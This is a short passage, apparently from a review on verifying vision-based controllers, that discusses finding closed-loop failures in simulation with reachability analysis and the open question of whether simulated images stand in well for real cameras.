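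Failures found in simulation are easier to transfer to the real system than proofs are, because engineers can recreate a simulated collision with the real camera and see whether it happens. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) searches for such failures by combining Hamilton–Jacobi analysis with images from a simulator.

The images in the taxiing and braking studies come from simulators, so the accuracy of these surrogates for real cameras is still unknown. In work on controller design, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026, *VISION-SLS*) safely drove a real ground vehicle using a low-dimensional reading learned from colour images, with error bounds that vary with the state. Their guarantee also depends on those bounds being correct.
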